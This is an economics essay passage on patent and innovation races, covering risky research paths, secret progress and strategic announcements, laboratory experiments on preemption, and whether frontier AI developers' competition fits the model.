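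The follower may behave differently if each addition to knowledge raises the hazard rate by more than the one before (ψ = 2). The leader then has a strong reason to build on what it knows, which can outweigh its reason to relax. In Doraszelski's main example of this kind, the follower spends less than the leader early in the race and more once it has enough knowledge of its own. The follower outspent the leader at every point in only 13% of the cases he examined with ψ = 2.

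The value of the patent can also change how a firm responds to its rival's progress. In an example with ψ = 1, firms spend less as their rival learns more if the patent has a low value, but more if it is worth a hundred times as much. Doraszelski explains that a rival close to success shortens the rest of the race, so a firm can make a large effort without having to keep it up for long.

In all these cases, past work can produce the discovery without further effort. Doraszelski suggests that if past work were useful only in combination with current work, the leader would have more reason to invest and might again outspend the follower. Whether a follower works harder to catch up therefore depends on how knowledge contributes to discovery. A leading laboratory can relax while it waits for the results of experiments it has already started, but it has to keep its researchers working if its knowledge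 only makes them more productive.

### Riskier and safer steps

A follower may also be able to choose a research path with more variable results. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reports that, in a two-stage model, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average. Judd (2003), in *Closed-loop equilibrium in a multi-stage innovation race*, finds that firms in a race for a small prize put relatively too much money into risky projects compared with what would be best for society.

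Liu's model lets us calculate how much a risky option helps the follower. Safe work adds one unit of progress a year. The firm that is ahead makes the discovery at hazard rate λ, and the follower cannot make the discovery until it takes the lead. A firm pays *c* per year to stay in the race for a prize worth *P*. The risky option changes progress at random, with standard deviation σ over a year.

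The follower gambles because a further setback costs it little when it can quit, and only overtaking brings it a chance of the prize. It quits when its deficit reaches a critical size, *k*\*. If the risky option is on average just as fast as safe work, solving Liu's equations gives

*k*\* = σ/√(2(*r* + λ)) × arcosh[(φ + √(φ² + 8))/4]

where φ = λ*P*/*c* and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine.

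Suppose the leader's hazard rate is 20% a year, discounting is negligible, and the leader earns twice its costs on average, so that φ is 2. If σ is 1, the follower stays until it is about 1.3 years of safe work behind, but if σ is 0.1, it quits when it is about seven weeks behind. The deficit at which it quits shrinks in proportion to σ, so without randomness even the smallest lead is decisive. A larger prize increases this deficit. With σ at 1 and φ at 10, the follower stays until it is almost 3.7 years behind.

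Liu also finds cases in which the leader takes the risky option. This can happen when the option is somewhat faster on average than safe work, but not by enough to justify the risk when the firms are close. A leader with a large lead may still choose it when the follower is about to quit, because a lucky step would drive the follower out for good and an unlucky one would leave the leader well ahead.

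## Secret progress and the choice to announce it

In all the races described so far, a firm learns sooner or later how far ahead its rival is. In practice, a firm may learn this only when the rival files for a patent or launches a product.

In the first example of the 1983 paper, the follower quits because it knows that the leader started earlier. If the starting dates were secret, a firm with ten weeks of experience would have to make the same choice whether its rival had nine weeks or eleven, because it would have the same information in both cases. A secret lead would still affect who wins, but it would not make the rival quit.

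A firm's estimate of its rival's position can still discourage it, and this estimate changes even when no news arrives. The longer the race lasts, the more time the rival has had to make progress. But a rival close to the finish would probably have won by now, so a long race also suggests that the rival is not that close.

### Estimating a rival's position

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, takes the two-stage race of Grossman and Shapiro and hides each firm's effort and breakthrough from the other. Both firms start without a breakthrough. Let *p* be the chance, in a firm's estimate, that its rival has made the breakthrough, given that nobody has the patent yet. If a firm's effort is *e*₀ before its breakthrough and *e*₁ afterwards, the estimate changes at the rate

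d*p*/d*t* = (1 − *p*)(*e*₀ − *pe*₁)

The *e*₀ term raises the estimate because a rival without a breakthrough may make one at any moment. The *e*₁ term lowers it because a rival with a breakthrough could already have won, so each day without a patent makes it less likely that the rival has had one. The two effects balance when *p* = *e*₀/*e*₁. A firm always works harder after its breakthrough than before, so the estimate levels off below certainty.

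In Vickers's two-stage example, the prize is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Solving Kocourek's equations for this example gives the following efforts.

| Estimated chance that the rival has made the breakthrough | Effort without a breakthrough | Effort with a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (at the start) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 58% (the limit) | 0.31 | 0.54 |

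A firm with a breakthrough speeds up because it is less and less likely to be alone in front, while a firm without one slows down because its own breakthrough would be worth less. The position a firm reaches with a breakthrough is worth 0.61 at the start but only 0.46 near the limit.

The discouragement is mild. Near the limit, a firm without a breakthrough still expects to gain 0.15 from the race, compared with 0.08 for a follower that knows it is a stage behind. As in Vickers's race, neither firm quits unless there is a fixed cost of staying in. With such a cost, a firm might quit once its estimate rose high enough, but it would quit because of the date, regardless of what its rival had achieved.

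The estimate does not level off below certainty in every race. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, work out the case where firms search for a new technology at a fixed hazard rate μ and then use it to develop a product at hazard rate λ. After time *t*, a firm's estimate that its rival has the technology is

*p*(*t*) = [(e^(−μ*t*) − e^(−λ*t*))/λ] / [e^(−μ*t*)/μ − e^(−λ*t*)/λ]

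If the search takes two years on average and development takes one, the estimate is 28% after one year, 39% after two and 48% after five, and it never exceeds 50%. If development takes longer than the search, the estimate rises toward 100%, because a rival can have the technology for a long time without winning.

Kocourek also considers a firm that may already have made the breakthrough before the race begins. Its rival starts out pessimistic, but as time passes without a patent, its estimate of the chance that the firm has the breakthrough eventually falls toward a long-run level. If the rival still has no breakthrough of its own, it then works harder. A suspected head start therefore deters the rival less over time, whereas a visible one continues to deter it for as long as the gap lasts.

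### When an announcement pays

Suppose a firm can prove it has made the breakthrough without revealing how. Kocourek mentions a drug company that publishes audited trial results but no details of the drug, and Samsung, which released a video of a folding phone.

A firm announces a breakthrough because the news discourages a rival that has none. But a rival that already has one, or makes one later, learns that the firms are level and works harder. The announcing firm also reveals more than it learns in return. Kocourek shows that the second firm to succeed never announces, since its news would only make the first work harder.

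The next table continues the example for a firm that makes its breakthrough at the very start of the race, when its rival certainly has none.

| | Rival's effort before its own breakthrough | Rival's effort if it then makes one | Value of the firm's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps quiet | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.607 |
| The firm announces | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.597 |

If the firm announces its progress, its rival slows by about 10% now but works 50% harder if it catches up. The firm does slightly better by keeping quiet, even though it is certain that its rival is behind.

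Announcing becomes more attractive when breakthroughs are slow to come, because the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. Kocourek measures difficulty by α*r*/*v*, where α is a multiplier on the cost of effort, *r* the discount rate and *v* the prize. He finds numerically that firms never announce if this number is below about 0.11 and announce at once if it is above about 0.17. In between, a firm with a breakthrough announces with a probability that falls over time, and after a certain date it never announces.

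If a firm discounts the future at 10% a year, these thresholds correspond to projects that would take it about 7 years and 9.6 years on average without a rival. Announcements meant only to discourage a rival therefore make sense for very long projects. Raising the prize lowers α*r*/*v*, so it makes firms more secretive.

Firms also keep late first-stage successes secret in two other models of two-stage races. In *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), where firms are unsure about each other's type and whether the project is feasible, a firm announces a first-stage success only if it comes early enough. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), no firm discloses an intermediate success after a certain time.

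Firms with different costs may also behave differently. In one of Kocourek's cases, effort costs one firm twice as much as the other. The lower-cost firm immediately announces any breakthrough it makes before a deadline, but none it makes afterwards. The higher-cost firm never announces. The lower-cost firm has more to gain from announcing because its rival is likely to stay behind for longer.

Secrecy makes little difference to the firms' overall profits. In the example without discounting, each firm expects to gain less than half a per cent more when progress is secret than when it is public. Kocourek finds that firms do better when progress is public if research is difficult enough. Letting firms choose whether to announce their progress is always at least as good for them as requiring either secrecy or disclosure.

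The rule may matter more to a contest organizer who wants the follower to keep working. In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2024) study a leader that needs one more breakthrough and a follower that needs two. The organizer can announce the follower's first breakthrough or keep it secret. They find that the follower never stops working earlier under secrecy than it would if the organizer announced the breakthrough.

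### Why a firm cannot prove that it has made no progress

A firm with a working prototype can show it, but showing an empty laboratory proves little because the firm may be keeping a prototype elsewhere. Kocourek therefore assumes that firms can prove they have succeeded but not that they haven't.

A firm without a breakthrough would sometimes like to prove that it has none. A rival that had made the breakthrough would reduce its effort if it knew it was alone in front, but a rival without one would work harder. The firm would therefore want to give this proof only to a rival that was ahead.

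In some races, a firm's silence shows that it has made no breakthrough. This is true when breakthroughs come so slowly that every firm would announce one immediately. Silence is uninformative if firms never announce their breakthroughs. An outsider with full access to a firm's work, such as the embedded evaluator that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions, might also be able to confirm a lack of progress.

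### Announcements that help the rival

Kocourek assumes that a rival learns nothing useful from the proof. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004) drops this assumption. In his model, the leader finishes the first of two steps and then decides whether to pay for the second. The follower cannot see this decision. If the leader publishes its result, the follower can use part of it but also learns that the leader will continue, because a firm about to quit would not pay even a small cost to publish.

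The quality of each firm's first result, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The second step costs *c* and yields a product worth (1 + *x*)/2 on average. If both firms finish, each earns a fraction α of its product's value. A firm that is sure its rival will finish therefore continues only if *x* is at least 2*c*/α − 1.

Let *c* be 0.5 and α be 0.7, and suppose that a follower with the worse result can close half the gap by reading the leader's publication. Solving Gill's equations gives three kinds of behaviour:

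- A leader with a result below 0.21 quits and publishes nothing.
- A leader with a result between 0.21 and 0.61 publishes it and goes on.
- A leader with a result above 0.61 goes on in secret, because publishing would help the follower too much.

A follower that sees no publication puts the chance that the leader is still in the race at 65%, and continues if its own result is at least 0.24. If the leader publishes, the follower needs a result of at least 0.43 to continue. A leader with a middling result therefore publishes to prove that it has not given up, while a leader with one of the best results keeps it secret.

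If competition between the finished products is fierce enough, the follower may assume that a silent leader is continuing the project, so disclosure does nothing more to deter it. In the published version of *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill (2008) finds that when development costs are low, the leader can deter its rival just as well without disclosing anything.

Kim and Poggi find another reason for secrecy, because a follower that learns of the leader's progress may change its method. In their model, a firm can develop the product slowly with existing technology or first search for a faster one. A follower that learns its rival has the faster technology may stop searching and use the old one, which gives it a better chance of finishing first. If the leader stays silent, the follower may waste time searching for a technology the leader already has.

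The leader could also patent the technology and charge the follower for a licence. Suppose direct development takes five years on average, the search takes two and a half, and development with the new technology takes one. Suppose also that a rival that discovers the technology independently can always keep using it, even if another firm holds the patent. Under Kim and Poggi's formula, firms then always patent and license the technology only if the prize is less than 5.8 times the average cost of direct development. For a larger prize, they keep the discovery secret at least some of the time. This agrees with Kocourek's finding that larger prizes encourage secrecy, although the reasons differ between the two models.

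Secrecy is less attractive if an intermediate result earns a reward of its own. Heesen (2017) shows in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* that scientists who want credit will share each result as soon as they have it, if the credit is large enough.

### Does bluffing make announcements worthless?

A firm without a breakthrough can claim to have one, and it would often gain by doing so if rivals believed unsupported claims. Rivals therefore have good reason to ignore them. Gill cites complaints that Microsoft sometimes announced software before developing it. He also cites a study of 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995, in which 60% took at least six months to reach the market and 22% took at least a year. A rival might have to wait that long to find out whether a claim was true.

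This objection defeats bare claims, but evidence can discourage a rival even if some firms can fake it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a firm has made the breakthrough. Every firm with the breakthrough stages a demonstration, and one in five firms without it fakes one. After seeing a demonstration, the rival should raise its estimate to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%. If every firm staged the same demonstration, the estimate would stay at 30%.

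Penalties for false claims can also make an announcement believable. Gill describes a model by Bayus and colleagues in which firms pay antitrust penalties if they miss an announced launch date. An early date can then deter a rival because it signals that the firm has low development costs.

Bluffing is therefore a serious problem for vague claims of progress, and a smaller one for results that outsiders can check. But checkable results usually reveal more about how the firm achieved them, so the firm has to weigh credibility against the help it gives its rival.

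### Publishing to set back a leader

Publishing can also hurt a rival without changing anyone's beliefs. A patent office grants a patent only for an invention that goes beyond the prior art, meaning what is already public. If a follower publishes results close to the leader's invention, the leader may have to do more work to get a patent.

According to Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, the conventional view is that firms publish defensively, about inventions they do not plan to patent. Gill reports a calculation by Baker and Mezzetti that one in six of the patents IBM received from 1996 to 2001 cited earlier disclosures in IBM's own technical bulletin. This suggests that the conventional view is not the whole explanation, because IBM was still seeking patents in areas where it had published.

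Publishing does not necessarily help a follower that wants the prize, because the follower has to meet the higher standard too. If publishing adds a stage for both firms in Vickers's example when the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the follower's chance of winning rises from 20% to 22%. But the race takes longer and costs more, so the value of the follower's position falls from 0.08 to 0.07. The value of the leader's position falls further, from 0.62 to 0.52. In this example, publishing would appeal only to a firm that also gains from the leader's delay, such as an incumbent that wants to keep a new product off the market.

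### When to claim the prize

A firm with something to patent may have to decide whether to patent it now or keep improving it. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a race in which each firm's invention improves in random steps that its rival cannot see. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. Preemption here means claiming the prize first, not making a rival give up.

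Hopenhayn and Squintani find an equilibrium in which a firm patents its invention once it is good enough, but the required standard falls over time. The longer the race has lasted, the more likely it is that the rival is about to patent, so each firm settles for less. The falling standard also makes a rival's progress simpler to estimate, because a rival that has not patented must be below today's standard, and knowing it was below yesterday's higher standard adds nothing.

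If the firms could see each other's progress, the race would end sooner on average. Each would want to patent just before its rival did, and the rival, foreseeing this, would want to patent earlier still. Secrecy reduces this pressure to patent early because a firm does not know whether its rival is close to patenting. The firms may still patent earlier than they would if they shared the profits.

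*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) applies a similar model to scientists, who may want to develop an idea before publishing it. Its example is Charles Darwin, who was preparing a full account of natural selection when a paper from Alfred Russel Wallace in 1858 led him to publish a short one.

If two equally able researchers get new ideas at a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, each holds an idea back until another year of work would add less than about 10% to its value. If ideas come faster, researchers publish sooner and their papers are less developed.

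Fear of losing the race can lead firms to end their research too soon for society's good. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, fitted a model of repeated patent races to data from the American seed-breeding industry in the late 1980s. They estimate that the best research time for a new seed was 43% longer than the time firms actually took. They also estimate that weakening patents until the industry supported two firms instead of four would raise welfare by 46%, but by only 5% if the number of firms stayed fixed. These estimates depend on how quickly a seed's value grows with further research. Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe this rate and chose it to fit other data.

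### Hidden failures and silent exits

A firm may also hide bad news. Kocourek describes a model by Akcigit and Liu in which a firm that learns a project is a dead end abandons it without telling anyone. Its rival keeps spending money on the same dead end and has less to spend on other projects.

Silence also makes it harder to judge whether a project is sound. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each firm that studies a bad one has a 50% chance of finding the flaw within a year. A firm that has found no flaw after a year should put the chance that the project is good at two in three. If it also knew that its rival had found no flaw, the chance would be four in five, and if it learned that its rival had found one, the chance would be zero. If firms hide their failures, the firm won't know what its rival found when it decides whether to continue.

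*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) describes earlier work in which firms that cannot see their rivals exit do more research before they invest. Investing first can be a bad sign, because the rival may have stayed out after finding a flaw, a problem economists call the winner's curse. In Bai's own model, firms cannot see their rivals invest either, so they have a stronger fear of being too late and tend to do less research.

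Forcing every firm to report its findings may not help. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, find that disclosure does not affect welfare if the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, because competition uses up all the gains either way. If one firm's findings are more public than the other's, welfare is highest when the difference is greatest, so a rule that promotes disclosure by everyone can reduce welfare.

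If the follower quits without announcing it, the leader also loses some of the benefit of having driven it out. In the 1983 race with an information lag, the leader wastes money on speed for at most one period. If it never learns that the follower has quit, it may keep paying for speed it no longer needs.

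## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

If firms can see each other's progress, epsilon-preemption should be easy to recognize, because the follower drops out soon after a gap opens, the leader then slows down to save money, and firms spend the most when they are level. Evidence that leaders usually win is not enough to show epsilon-preemption, since leaders would also win most races in which the follower kept competing to the end.

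A follower that stays in the race contradicts the theory only if the theory predicts that it would quit. We therefore need to know whether the rivals could see each other's progress, whether only one of them could win the prize, and whether the race met the room-for-one condition.

### A laboratory version of the 1983 race

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play a version of the deterministic race with an information lag. Two players raced to 16 points for a prize of 20, which they split if they tied. In each round, a player could do nothing, work slowly and gain one point at a cost of 0.2, or work fast and gain two points at a cost of 0.8. Both chose at the same time, and each saw the other's choice, points and costs before the next round.

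Kassab and Xie took this version from Halmenschlager (2006), *Spillovers and absorptive capacity in a patent race*, which adds one feature to the race of Fudenberg and colleagues. If both players worked in the same round, each gained an extra point, which represents what firms learn from each other's research. The bonus was the same for both, so it did not change the gap between them.

Each person played ten races against changing opponents. Some races began level, and in others one player began two or four points ahead. The follower, or both players in a level race, started with no points in the long races and eight points in the short ones.

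In equilibrium, level players work fast and a follower two or more points behind quits. The room-for-one condition does not hold, because two level players who work fast throughout each make a profit (5.2 in a long race). But the prediction does not depend on that condition, since a follower this far behind has nothing to gain, however large the prize.

About 95% of the players who started ahead won. Their rivals often kept working, however, as the next table shows.

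| Gap at the start of the round | Follower does nothing | Follower works slowly | Follower works fast | Leader works slowly | Leader works fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 18% | 61% | 24% | 73% |
| 3 points | 33% | 21% | 47% | 53% | 44% |
| 4 points | 53% | 16% | 31% | 45% | 51% |

When the gap was five points or more, followers did nothing about 94% of the time and leaders worked slowly about 72% of the time. The theory predicts both behaviors, but at a much smaller gap.

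The prediction about level players did better. If we score slow work as 1 and fast work as 2, average effort in the long races was 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. The order was the same in the short races.

Kassab and Xie report how much of the possible profit each pair lost, so we can estimate roughly what the race cost them. The observed costs in the next table include the prizes lost in the five races, out of 470, that nobody won.

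| Start of the race | Cost to the pair in theory | Cost to the pair in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Long race, level | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Long race, leader 2 points ahead | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Long race, leader 4 points ahead | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Short race, level | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Short race, leader 2 points ahead | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Short race, leader 4 points ahead | 0.8 | 2.0 |

In theory, a two-point lead reduces the cost of a long race by 71%, but in the experiment it reduced the cost by about 19%. The player with the lead nearly always won, but the lead did little to prevent competition.

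### Were the followers making a mistake?

Some followers probably did not understand the race at first. When the short races came first, followers' choices matched the prediction in 43% of rounds in the first half of the session and 69% in the second half. When the long races came first, the figure rose only from 41% to 47%. Part of the larger improvement may come from the long races, where players have more time to get far apart and the decision to quit becomes easier.

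Chasing the leader may also have been more sensible than the theory suggests. Suppose the leader is 10 points from the finish and the follower is 11. If the follower works fast and the leader works slowly, both end the round 8 points from the finish, and a level race from there is worth 7.6 to each. A round of fast work costs 0.8, so it is worthwhile for the follower if the leader works slowly at least 11% of the time. Leaders two points ahead worked slowly in 24% of rounds. If leaders one point ahead did so as often, a follower one point behind was right to chase. A follower two points behind usually needs the leader to slow down twice, so chasing is less likely to be worthwhile.

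The prize in this experiment was 25 times the cost of a fast round, so staying in the race could be worthwhile for the follower even if the leader lapsed only occasionally.

The bonus point may have encouraged followers too. Kassab and Xie find that players worked harder after a round in which they received it, and interpret the bonus as an incentive to invest. But a player receives the bonus only after working in that round, so the same pattern would appear if some people simply kept working from one round to the next.

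### Contests decided partly by luck

The discouragement prediction is that, in races where the follower can still win by luck, both sides ease off as the gap widens, and the follower does so faster. *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012) tested this with 108 students, who each played 20 contests. The first player to win two rounds won the contest. In each round, both players bid between 0 and 100, paid what they had bid, and then saw the other's bid and who had won.

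In the simplest version, the only prize was 100 for winning the contest, and a player who bid *x* against a rival's *y* won the round with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If the contest reaches a third round, each player should bid 25 for an even chance of 100, so reaching that round is worth 50 − 25 = 25. In the second round, the leader gets 100 by winning and a position worth 25 by losing, while the follower gets a position worth 25 by winning and nothing by losing. The follower therefore has a third as much to gain and should bid a third as much.

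| | Predicted bid | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| First round, each player | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Second round, leader | 14.1 | 28.5 |
| Second round, follower | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Third round, winner of the second | 25.0 | 33.2 |
| Third round, loser of the second | 25.0 | 31.7 |

The follower bid less than the leader, as predicted, but five times the predicted amount. After losing the first round, it should have cut its bid sharply but instead raised it slightly. The leader won the second round 61% of the time, compared with a predicted 75%.

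Leaders seem to bid more because they have more to gain, not because winning a round makes them more confident. In another version of the experiment, Mago and colleagues gave a prize of 25 for each round and made luck matter more, so that both players had the same incentive in the second round. The winner of the first round then bid 24.4 and the loser 23.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

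In theory, this contest does not meet the room-for-one condition, because each player should expect to gain 18. A player can also stay in by bidding almost nothing, so the theory predicts that the follower will bid less but not exit. In practice, the two players together spent about 122 on a prize of 100, and each lost 11 on average. Their overbidding made the contest unprofitable for two players, yet they kept bidding. The overbidding shrank with experience but was still clear in the last five contests.

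The model in Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty*, which adds chance to their race, did worse in an earlier test. *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened. Level players invested more near the end, as the theory predicts, but this is weak support because investment generally rose with progress. Mago and colleagues point out that Zizzo's subjects had limited budgets in a contest that required ten wins. The subjects had to decide how to spread their money over the whole race as well as how to respond to the gap, which makes the result hard to interpret.

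### Why people stay in

Economists have proposed several reasons why people spend too much in contests. Some people may enjoy winning for its own sake. Mago and colleagues cite an experiment by Sheremeta in which about half of the subjects paid to compete for a prize worth nothing. Other people may care more about beating their rival than about their own earnings.

People may also fail to treat past spending as sunk. Mago and colleagues found that players who had spent more in the first two rounds bid more in the third. These players may have been trying to justify what they had already spent, or some people may bid high in every round. A follower that wants to recover its losses is harder to drive out.

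Individuals also differed greatly. In the simplest version of the contest, where theory predicts that everyone will spend 32 on average, one person averaged 11 and another 128. Stubborn players seem to be far more common in these experiments than in the earlier example, where a 1% chance that the follower was stubborn barely weakened preemption. If firms behaved the same way, a leader could not safely assume that a rival slightly behind would drop out.

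### Gradual responses to small differences

*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studies races with several prizes and no fixed end, where a firm that loses one prize can compete for the next. In theory, small changes in the costs or prizes determine whether competition continues or one firm becomes entrenched as the leader. Subjects in the experiment responded much less to these changes than the theory predicts, and most versions of the race tended toward an entrenched leader. The 2008 version of the paper adds that investment is highest when the rivals are close.

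Breitmoser and colleagues explain the behaviour better with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. In this model, behaviour changes smoothly when the situation changes slightly, whereas epsilon-preemption requires even the smallest lead to end the contest. The first experiment looks much more like a smooth response. The share of followers who do nothing is 21% when the gap is two points, 33% at three and 53% at four, and it is above 90% for wide gaps.

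Followers may also respond to how much they would gain by catching up. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment in which each innovation moves a firm up one step and firms earn money according to their positions. More competition means that level firms earn less. Kassab and Xie report the main result: more competition makes level firms invest more and firms that are behind invest less. This fits Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, where the follower quits if drawing level is not worth the cost of a breakthrough. However, the prize in the experiment is divisible, because a firm can earn money in second place.

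Players who are level can sometimes avoid an expensive contest by cooperating. Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, gave players that option in a race based on the 1983 model. In theory, a leader more than one step ahead never cooperates, since its rival has nothing to offer and is about to quit anyway. Firms that do cooperate save money by working slowly. The results of 86 races support these predictions, though less clearly than the theory would suggest. According to Kassab and Xie, players who started level were more likely to cooperate but stopped as they approached the finish.

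These experiments provide little evidence about hidden progress. Kassab and Xie let players see everything after each round, and they name unequal information as a subject for future work. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) gave players private information about their own costs, but the players had to decide when to claim a prize that was growing in value. Testing the information lag would require varying how late players learn of a rival's progress and checking whether followers tolerate a larger deficit when they learn later.

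Other experiments are closer to real research but harder to compare with the theory. In *Experiments in Multi-Stage R&D Competition* (Sbriglia and Hey, 1994), players compete to find a hidden combination of letters by paying for trials. Kassab and Xie argue that such tasks are too complex to yield clear predictions. If a player stops buying trials, it is hard to tell whether she stopped because she fell behind or because she ran out of ideas.

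### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Field evidence is harder to interpret because outsiders rarely know how hard competitors are trying or how close they are to success. Mago and colleagues describe the evidence on patent races as inconclusive and note that most field studies of such contests use sport, where the score is public. They cite a study by Malueg and Yates of best-of-three tennis matches between equally skilled players. The match results fit the effect of incentives, as in Mago and colleagues' own experiment, and show no additional effect of confidence.

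A tennis match has a visible score and one winner, but it cannot be used to test whether a lead makes the opponent withdraw, because a player who is a set down has already travelled to the tournament and saves little by leaving. Malueg and Yates also observed only who won, so they had to infer effort from the results.

Hopenhayn and Squintani studied the American seed-breeding industry, which lacked two of the conditions for preemption. The industry supported four firms, and a firm that lost one patent race could enter the next. Their estimates also assume a race model, so they do not test whether a lead deters rivals.

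A better setting would let outsiders see each firm's progress and include some accident that changes the gap between them. A failed drug trial, for example, sets one company back without its rivals causing it. If the rivals were spending heavily only because the race was close, they should then slow down. But several drugs for the same disease can be profitable, so a follower that stays in the race might be aiming for second place. To count its persistence against the theory, a researcher would have to show that second place was worth less than the remaining cost.

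### Rivals that never start

Even good data on active competitors cannot show how many firms stayed out of a race because a rival had a lead, since those firms leave no record of racing. If the theory is right, the strongest cases of epsilon-preemption are therefore the least likely to appear in the data.

Suppose a small lead arises in 100 projects. In 80, the conditions for preemption hold, so the rival never starts. In the other 20, the rival can leapfrog the leader or expect a profit from behind, so both firms compete. A researcher who collects all the visible races finds only these 20, and the follower has stayed in every one. Small leads deterred the rival in 80% of the projects, but the researcher could easily conclude from the visible races that they never do.

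The 80 projects with only one firm don't show whether that firm preempted its rivals. A rival may have stayed away because it lacked the skills or thought the idea was bad. Counting every lone developer as a case of preemption would be the opposite mistake, and would make the theory look much stronger than it is.

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray famously filed for the telephone on the same day, an example used in an article on IPWatchdog, a website about patents. According to the article, discussions of patent races usually rest on theory alone, and its author and Jeffrey Kuhn developed the first method of identifying real ones. Two inventors who file on the same day have both stayed in the race to the end, so we can learn about close races from such examples, but not how often a lead prevents one.

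Researchers can reduce the problem by using records that firms make before deciding whether to start a project, such as research proposals and budgets. They would then see the projects that a company considered and dropped after learning of a rival. They could also compare projects where the rival's lead was public with projects where it was secret, provided the two groups were otherwise similar. If small leads deter entry, firms should start fewer projects when the lead is public.

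An experiment avoids the selection problem because the experimenter chooses who starts behind and records the follower even if it does nothing. Brüggemann and Bizer (2016) review laboratory research on innovation and repeat the usual judgement that such experiments are good at identifying causes but their results may not apply elsewhere. In this case, there are specific reasons to think the experiments understate how often firms quit.

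Kassab and Xie's players paid 20 Canadian cents for each round of fast work. They paid nothing to stay in the race without working, or to stop and start again. A player who quit at the start of a long race could not go home or turn to another project, and had to watch the leader work for up to 14 rounds of about a minute each. By contrast, a firm that keeps a laboratory open has to pay its staff every month and could use them for something else.

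## Whether frontier AI developers fit the model

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have to pay for computing power and specialist staff for as long as they compete, so their research has the high minimum cost that makes preemption more plausible. It is more doubtful that they meet the other conditions for epsilon-preemption: that a follower cannot overtake the leader, that the race has room for only one firm, and that the follower knows it is behind.

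### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any later model. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

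These figures count models, so they include cases where a firm overtook itself, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.5 Pro outscored GPT-5.4 Pro. Globaia, a website with charts of AI progress, counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories. Its page is undated, but the count is probably more recent than Epoch AI's table from the summer of 2026, because Globaia's top score is 174 and Epoch's is 161. Twelve changes since February 2024 would mean a laboratory kept the lead for ten to twelve weeks on average.

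A laboratory can also regain the lead after a long time behind. According to the news site ProPakistani, Anthropic led in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not regain the lead until June 2026, with Claude Fable 5. A firm that quit as soon as it fell behind would have left the race two years earlier.

But changes in the public lead do not prove that one firm leapfrogged another in accumulated progress. Suppose two firms advance at the same pace and take turns releasing their latest model, with seven weeks between releases. The newest model is always the best, so the public lead changes every seven weeks, even if one firm is always a week ahead internally.

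### Leads too small to measure

When Claude Fable 5 took first place, ProPakistani reported its score as 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro's as 160. The order is reversed in the table that Epoch AI published with its finding on GPT-4, where GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can shift when results for other models arrive.

The confidence ranges for these two models run from about 158 to about 170. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress is worth slightly less than 2 points. The ranges probably overstate the doubt about which model is ahead, because some errors affect both models equally and don't change their order. Even so, the index cannot reliably identify a leader that is only a few weeks ahead.

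The top models were also close on another index in the summer of 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In theory, the firm slightly behind in such a race should quit at once, but here that firm may not know it is behind.

### Is there a single prize?

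Several developers can share the prize in the race for the best model. Epoch AI's table lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba that customers could use at the same time, so a developer in second place can still earn revenue. Customers also care about price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that the three leading models differed more in cost than in capability.

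A weaker model can also serve a different market. In November 2026, the start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which scored only 20 on the Intelligence Index. But according to Artificial Analysis (2026), no other model had a better combination of capability and small size. Thinking Machines may not have been trying to build the best model.

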